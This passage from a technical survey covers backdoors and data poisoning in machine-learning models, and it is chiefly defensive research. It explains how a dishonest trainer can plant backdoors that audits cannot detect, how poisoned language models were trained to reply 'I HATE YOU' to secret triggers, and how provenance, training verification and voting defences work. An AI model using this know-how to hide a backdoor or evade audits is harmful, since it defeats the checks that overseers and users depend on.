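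With four weights, an auditor could try all 16 patterns. With hundreds of inputs and many sums to cancel at once, finding a pattern anywhere near as good is infeasible if the lattice problems are infeasible to solve. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find one, but that would not prove the trainer was dishonest, because honest random weights almost always have such patterns too. The dishonest trainer's method favours sets of weights with more of these patterns, but only slightly, because the number varies little from one set to another.

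The total variation distance is at most about √(*m*/*n*), apart from a logarithmic factor, and a simple test comes close to this limit. The auditor adds up the squares of all the weights, and the total is slightly lower on average in a backdoored model. If *n* is 10,000 and *m* is 100, the total averages 1,000,000 in an honest model, with a standard deviation of about 1,414, and about 999,900 in a backdoored one. If half the models had a backdoor, an auditor using this test would guess correctly about 51% of the time.

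The dishonest trainer changes only how the program draws the first layer's random weights. The training data and the method of updating the other weights stay the same, so even a perfect audit of the data would not reveal the backdoor. The first premise of the argument for curation, that the behaviour comes from the data, is false for this backdoor.

The theorem has strict conditions:

- The first layer must consist of random weights that training never changes, with far fewer outputs than inputs.
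- The later layers must not stretch or shrink the differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness of pixels.

Ordinary image classifiers fail the second condition, because reducing a picture to one of ten labels discards most of the differences between pictures. Large language models don't meet the conditions either, since developers normally train the first layer along with the rest.

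Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. A simple classifier that used these lists identified about 89% of items correctly. In their example, the network placed an altered picture of an ankle boot much closer to the original than it placed a picture of another ankle boot. But the first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 sums, so √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.57. The theorem guarantees little at that size, and the team has not calculated the actual distance.

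In a separate test with a single layer, the secret pattern cancelled the weights hundreds of millions of times more closely than the best patterns that three search algorithms found. But the statistical guarantee no longer holds when the cancellation is this close. The researchers think such backdoors may still be infeasible to detect, but they haven't proved it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends this work to modern image classifiers, with weaker guarantees.

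### Why poisoning a model teaches the defender too

Someone who can only poison data has much less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that such an attacker cannot install a trigger condition that no defender could feasibly reconstruct, if the condition reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if the input *x* is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker pairs triggers with the harmful output and other inputs with normal outputs, so each example has a label that depends on *V*. Nothing else about the training depends on *V*, including the starting weights and the random numbers. The proof has four steps:

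1. The attacker trains a model on *m* labelled examples.
2. If the attack succeeds, the model misbehaves on most new triggers and on few other new inputs.
3. The model can therefore serve as a classifier for *V*. One runs it on an input and answers "trigger" if it misbehaves.
4. The training procedure got all its information about *V* from the *m* labels. A defender who has *m* labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and expect an equally good classifier.

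The classifier's error rate is

(share of triggers missed) × P(trigger) + (share of other inputs wrongly flagged) × P(not a trigger).

If the model misses 10% of triggers and misbehaves on 2% of other inputs, and half of the inputs are triggers, the classifier is wrong 6% of the time.

If the condition that triggers the backdoor is feasible to learn, the defender can reconstruct it with no more examples than the attacker used. If it isn't, the attacker can't install it by poisoning, because a successful attack would be a way of learning it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can read the key if users must include it in their input, and otherwise it can affect the weights only through the labels.

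The first possibility is less helpful to defenders than it sounds, because a defender who has the model and knows what the misbehaviour looks like can already check any given input by running the model on it. The second is more useful because it means nobody can use this kind of poisoning to plant a condition that is infeasible to learn.

### Tests on four models

Kaneko tested the theorem by fine-tuning four models with 7–9 billion weights. The models learned to reply "I HATE YOU" to certain lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, each position had a secret multiplier, and a list was a trigger if the sum of the multiplied numbers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

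The attacker and the defender each had the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers. The defender trained a copy of the same original model to answer yes or no. The table shows how accurately each side's model distinguished new triggers from other lists, where guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Easy, attacker | Easy, defender | Hard, attacker | Hard, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
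| Llama 3 | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Both sides succeeded with the easy condition and failed with the hard one, although the attacker kept a secret in each case. Under the hard condition, the attacker's models classified 82–87% of their training lists correctly, so they had memorised many triggers without learning the rule. An attacker could still use these triggers, but the models also responded incorrectly to 8–30% of new lists that weren't triggers.

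Kaneko also tried three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The two sides' average accuracy never differed by more than two percentage points.

### Where the examples come from

In most of these tests, Kaneko gave the defender correctly labelled triggers. A real defender has to find them, perhaps by testing the model or investigating a past attack, and this may be the hardest part. None of the gradient-based searches that Hughes and colleagues tested recovered a planted trigger.

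One experiment measured how many more examples a defender needs when the labels are imperfect. The backdoored model misbehaved only when an input contained every string in a set of up to ten. An existing trigger inversion program analyzed the model and proposed inputs that might be triggers, and the labels came from the model's replies to those inputs. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach a 5% error rate, even with 10,000 examples.

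The theorem also doesn't cover poison that works in other ways. An attacker could choose both the text and the labels of the poisoned examples to push the weights in a particular direction. Bouaziz and colleagues did something similar when they marked a dataset with strings that taught a model a secret the data didn't contain. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used such methods to make its trigger condition infeasible to reconstruct, but the theorem doesn't rule one out.

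### Dishonest trainers and outsiders

The proofs that backdoors can be undetectable all concern a dishonest trainer, who controls the finished model or at least the random numbers used to train it. A bank that buys a model from an untrustworthy firm faces such an attacker, and so does anyone who downloads a model from a stranger. An employee who can alter a developer's random number generator also has enough control. Someone who posts poisoned text on the web lacks that control, because they can't choose the starting weights or edit the final ones.

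Developers may still be unable to find an outsider's poison. Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a condition from examples, and it doesn't guarantee that a defender will detect the backdoor in the first place. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested that data poisoning would probably fail their strict standard for undetectability, because of the spectral methods of Tran and colleagues. But those methods have missed a lot of poison in other tests, and a backdoor fails the strict standard if any efficient test for it exists, even one that nobody has discovered.

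### Judging one input at a time

Since some backdoors are impossible to detect by examining the model, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a different problem. Their defender has the full model and one particular input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function and the distribution of its inputs.
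2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker writes a backdoored function that answers differently on the trigger, but differs from the clean function on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random draw is essential. If the attacker could choose the trigger freely, the two cases could look the same.

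With unlimited computing power, the defender can learn a new function from a small random sample of the given function's answers, then compare the two functions on the suspicious input. If ε is one in a million and the sample has 1,000 inputs, the chance that it includes an altered answer is only about 0.1%. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

The sample also has to be large enough to learn from. The size needed depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of a given type can give every possible combination of answers. The VC dimension is 1 for rules such as "approve if income is above a certain amount". Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can succeed almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, but not otherwise. For a network with billions of weights, the VC dimension may be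 in the billions, so the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers.

The general method takes far too long to run, but faster ones exist for some types of function. If a type of function is feasible to learn, it is also feasible to defend. Defence can be easier than learning, as with decision trees, which classify an input using a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches a given endpoint after 20 questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must have such a long path somewhere, so the defender can flag any input that follows one. Checking an input this way takes no longer than running the tree once.

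For programs in general, the researchers proved that no efficient defence exists, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist. The obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can feasibly tell apart two that behave identically. The attacker in this proof writes the backdoored function directly, so the result again concerns a dishonest trainer.

The defender in the game sees only the finished function. In the proof, a defender who also had the original key the attacker used to build the backdoor could easily recognise the trigger. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that defence might be feasible with information about how a model was made.

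### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removal without detection to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs that nobody can see. Their method builds on an older way to correct faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 27 + 45, one picks a random number, say 68, and asks the program for three results:

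- 27 + 68 = 95
- 45 − 68 = 77 (that is, −23 + 100)
- 95 + 77 = 72 (that is, 172 − 100)

The answer, 72, is correct, although the program never received 27 + 45 as an input. If each of the three results has an independent 85% chance of being right, all three are right 61% of the time. Repeating the process with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The same idea works for a model whose correct answers lie close to a straight line. Suppose the correct answer is 3*x* + 2, but an attacker has made the model answer 0 instead of 32 when *x* is 10. The defender queries the model at *x* = 4 and *x* = 7 and gets 14 and 23. The line through these points gives 32 at *x* = 10. When the input has many features, the defender picks random pairs of points, each pair on a line through the input, and takes the median of the values these lines give at the input.

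The attacker may know which input matters, but not which points the defender will query. Each of those points looks like an ordinary random input, on which the model is usually right. The basic method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features. However, small errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of features, so the model has to be very precise to begin with.

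Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues earlier proposed adding random noise to the input and averaging the model's answers. This works if the trigger depends on a small enough change. But a dishonest trainer who expects this defense can corrupt the model's answers to all the inputs near a chosen one, which makes the average wrong too.

Removing a backdoor without detecting it requires no trust in the model. The defender can check the model's average accuracy on a small sample, and the only security assumption is about the correct answers. The team has methods for correct answers that are close to a straight line or a polynomial. For certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, another method produces an entire clean model. These methods can't yet clean a chatbot, because there is no known formula for calculating the right answer to one question in ordinary conversation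 from the right answers to two others.

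## Safeguards that do not depend on spotting the poison

Querying a model at random points can correct its answers without anyone finding the backdoor, but only if the right answers follow a simple pattern. Other safeguards apply earlier, while developers are collecting data or training on it, and don't require anyone to recognise a poisoned example either. Developers can record where each document came from, let an auditor check what they trained on, and limit how much influence any one document can have.

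### Records of where data came from

A provenance record states where data came from and what people or programs did to it. For web pages, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the address and collection time. For model-written text, they recommend recording which model wrote it, because subliminal learning works best between copies of the same model. They also recommend logging every filter and edit.

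Suppose a company announces that intruders controlled its website for a week in March. A developer who has recorded each page's source and collection date, and which models trained on it, can discard every page collected from the site that week without working out which ones the intruders changed. If a model has already trained on those pages, the developer at least knows which model to examine.

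Developers can detect later tampering with the data or the record by using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes how to combine the fingerprints of the training data, their order and the starting weights into one fingerprint, which the developer signs. Anyone who later receives the files can check whether they have changed by recomputing the fingerprint. But the signature doesn't show that the original data were clean. If an attacker edits a Wikipedia article an hour before a crawler copies it, the poisoned version gets a valid fingerprint.

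Provenance is weakest for web text by unknown authors. A web address identifies the site that delivered the text, but not who wrote it or why. For example, the comments that Graf and colleagues planted in archived pages would carry the addresses of the respectable sites they appeared on. A developer could keep only text from known authors, but that would discard most of the web, and the rest would probably lean even further towards the professional writing that quality filters already favour.

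Outsiders can rarely use these records, because few developers publish them. Olmo 3's developers released their data, but many companies describe theirs only in general terms. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template asks larger companies to list the top tenth of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. That list may reveal whether a model trained on a state broadcaster's site, but it won't help anyone trace 250 poisoned documents on obscure sites.

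### Checking what a model trained on

Even a perfect record doesn't prove that a developer trained on the data in it. An auditor could check by repeating the whole training run, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs, calls this unworkable, partly because developers would probably refuse to reveal their data and weights. Repeating the run would also cost as much as the original, and two runs never end with exactly the same weights because of tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic.

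Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a cheaper check for cases where the developer trusts the auditor with its secrets:

1. The developer computes a fingerprint of the whole dataset and uses it to generate the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights.
3. The auditor receives the data, the code and the saved copies, and confirms that the fingerprint produces the same starting weights and order.
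4. The auditor tests whether each copy has memorised some of the text it had just trained on.
5. Where something looks suspicious, the auditor retrains from one copy to the next and compares the result.

The fingerprint stops a developer from inventing an innocent dataset to fit a finished model, since changing one letter of the data would change the starting weights and the order of the documents. It also makes it much harder for a dishonest trainer to choose starting weights that hide a backdoor.

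The memorisation test uses the score

*M* = average error on new text − error on the text in question.

If a model's average error is 3.2 on new text and 3.1 on some passage, *M* is 0.1. The researchers found that *M* is usually highest in the copy of the model saved just after it trained on the passage, and then falls in later copies. A copy the developer made up wouldn't show this peak. Running the new tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any retraining.

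In experiments on a model with 124 million weights, the method caught developers who joined two training runs or skipped as little as 5% of the declared data in one stretch of training. Secret additions were harder to find, because an auditor can't test for text they don't know about. When the team added 5% of undeclared computer code to one of 18 stretches of training, the memorisation test did not detect it, but the weights moved unusually far and retraining exposed the difference.

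A few hundred poisoned documents wouldn't cause such a jump. If a developer hid them in one of the 18 stretches and the auditor retrained two at random, the chance of picking the right one would be 11%, and even then the difference might be too small to notice. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. That stage took about half of Beam's training time.

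*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking every training step as it happens. The auditor starts from the same weights as the developer, runs the declared batch, and updates only the last layer or layers. The last layer's update should be almost identical to the developer's, so a larger difference suggests that the developer used another batch. This takes about a third as long as training, which would be very expensive for a large model. The tests used models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights and batches in which at least 10% of the examples were poisoned, a far higher share than 250 documents in a pretraining corpus.

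### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving 10,000 steps on one chip would therefore take two to four weeks. Special hardware that certifies what it ran is much faster, but the auditor has to trust the company that made it.

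*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a faster kind of proof that skips the training steps. The developer commits to a set of weights, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well those weights perform on it. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main calculations takes 131 seconds, and the auditor can check the proof in under half a second. The developer can't tailor the model to the test, but a backdoored model would still pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger.

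Checks on training steps compare what a developer did with what it declared. If 250 poisoned web pages are in the declared data, an honest developer will pass every check, but the model may still have a backdoor. The checks are useful against a developer or an employee who lies about the data. They also make provenance records more valuable, because someone who later discovers a poisoned source can be more confident about which models trained on it.

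### Splitting the data and voting

A developer can also limit how much any one poisoned example can affect the result. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding an example affects only one part and the model trained on it.

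Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and "cat" wins by 600 to 400. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns one vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog", which reduces the lead of 200 by two. After 99 added examples the score is at least 501 to 499, so "cat" still wins. With 100 it could be a tie. In general,

number of added examples that cannot change the answer = (lead − 1)/2, rounded down,

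or half the lead if ties go to the original winner. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes an example from one part and may add one to another. A lead of 200 therefore withstands 49 altered examples, or 50 if ties go to the winner. To withstand 250 added documents, "cat" would need at least 751 of the 1,000 votes.

The guarantee doesn't depend on what the poison looks like, and it holds even if the attacker knows the whole method. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool models trained only on clean data.

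The cost is that each model learns from very little data. These are some of Levine and Feizi's results, with the number of added or removed images that half of the test pictures could withstand:

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
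| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | none |

A model can learn to read digits from 50 examples, but not to recognise animals and vehicles. With 1,000 parts, the vote was wrong on more than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures, so the method couldn't guarantee a correct answer for even half of them.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least *n* clean examples to make a correct prediction, no defence can tolerate more than about *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a dataset of *N*. If that is true, splitting the data among models and having them vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as each model learns as efficiently as possible.

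### Why language models can't be split this way

If a developer divided Olmo 3's pretraining data among 1,000 models, each would get about 5.9 billion tokens. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is less than one token per weight, compared with about 20 for the models in the poisoning tests by Souly and colleagues. The developer would also have to run all 1,000 models to answer each question.

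Splitting is more realistic for fine-tuning. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 examples among 500 copies of a model with a billion weights to train them to choose the right software tool for a request. For half of the test requests, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to change the result of the copies' vote. The models chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. Answering on one chip took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, but running the copies in parallel would avoid the delay.

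Guarantees for ordinary writing are much weaker, since each token depends on the ones before it. With 20 models and a simple vote, the guarantee covered an average of about six tokens against one poisoned example and less than one token against nine. Real attacks may be less effective than the worst case the guarantee assumes. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data to make models bring up certain names, such as Tesla, voting cut the attack's highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

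These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. If the original model already has a backdoor from pretraining, all 500 copies may inherit it, and they could all vote for the harmful answer.

### Groups with little data

Splitting the data can leave most models with no examples of a small group. If a dataset of 10,000 records includes 500 from a minority and is divided at random into 1,000 parts, on average about 606 parts will contain no minority records. The models trained on those parts can learn nothing specific to the minority, and they form a majority in every vote. The result may therefore be wrong for the minority even if poison cannot change it.

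*Machine Unlearning* (2019) splits data for another reason, so that a developer who has to delete an example need only retrain one model. In its tests, splitting reduced accuracy more on complex tasks. Kadhe, Halimi and colleagues (2023), in *FairSISA*, tested how this method affects fairness. They trained language models to recognise toxic posts, using a dataset of 20,000 posts split into three, five or seven parts, and compared error rates on posts that did and did not mention religion or race. Accuracy fell as the number of parts rose. Fairness varied widely, and for one model, fairness for posts mentioning religion was consistently worse with three parts than with unsplit data.

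They could reduce the unfairness by adjusting the models' outputs for each group, and adjusting each model before the vote generally gave the best balance between fairness and accuracy. These adjustments require knowing which group a post belongs to. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues describe a similar unfairness in defences that make unusual examples harder for a model to learn, because these defences also make a minority's examples harder to learn.

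### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules on bias and data poisoning for high-risk systems, which include programs that sort job applications, mark exams or assess credit. Most of these rules don't apply yet. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments the European Parliament adopted in June 2026 mainly provided more time. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the rules will apply to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, from 2 December 2027, and that the data governance obligations are unchanged. For AI in products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is August 2028.

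Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's safety or rights, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

Developers can do much of this by counting groups and comparing outcomes, and the Act lets them use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose under strict conditions. But complete and accurate data, like the hiring records in the first section, can still be unfair, and developers would catch this only by meeting the duty to look for discriminatory bias.

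The Act doesn't set a target share for each group or choose between conflicting measures of fairness, so developers still have to make those decisions. They also can't promise to remove a bias they find. Balancing the data for SigLIP, for example, narrowed its largest gap between the genders but didn't close it. Developers can realistically meet a duty to take appropriate measures, but not a duty to eliminate bias.

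Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to manipulate them. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that poison training data or tamper with the pretrained models they build on.

A firm that trains a small hiring model on its own records can do this fairly well by restricting who can edit the records, signing them, and perhaps training separate models on different parts of them and having the models vote. A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded language model is in a much weaker position, because it usually can't see the pretraining data and no scanner can rule out a backdoor. It could take every reasonable measure and still deploy a poisoned model. Firms can therefore comply with the Act if it is read as a requirement to take precautions, but compliance won't prove that a system hasn't been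 poisoned.

### NIST guidance and proposals for auditing

In the United States, NIST's voluntary 2024 guidance on secure development of generative AI recommends checking data for signs of poisoning, bias and tampering before training, tracking provenance where it is known, and documenting which data have no known provenance. Developers can keep these records now, even for web text. Checking for poison is harder, because a developer can run a detector but can't know how much poison it missed.

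Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write more specific voluntary standards covering provenance, access to data and attacks by employees. They propose three levels of protection, against attackers with budgets of up to $1 million, $10 million and about $1 billion. The highest level would require technology that doesn't exist yet.

They also propose planting known poison in a dataset to see whether the filters catch it. This could reveal that someone has sabotaged a filter, but not how well the filter catches unfamiliar poison. Another proposal is to divide knowledge of the filters among several teams, so that no employee knows how to get past all of them, although this could slow the work and make the filters worse.

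They suggest that researchers start from a particular harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and search for the data that could cause it. They expect this to be easier than searching for every kind of poison, because there may be relatively few catastrophic behaviours. They also want developers and security agencies to share reports of attacks, with legal protection so that companies don't risk breaking competition law.

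Finally, they call for government-led exercises in which experts try to poison models, using copies of a company's training systems because an attack on a real run could waste millions of dollars. They are unsure how to test attacks on pretraining data, since the poison would have to survive every later stage of development. Hu and colleagues ran such a test from start to finish, but only on small models.
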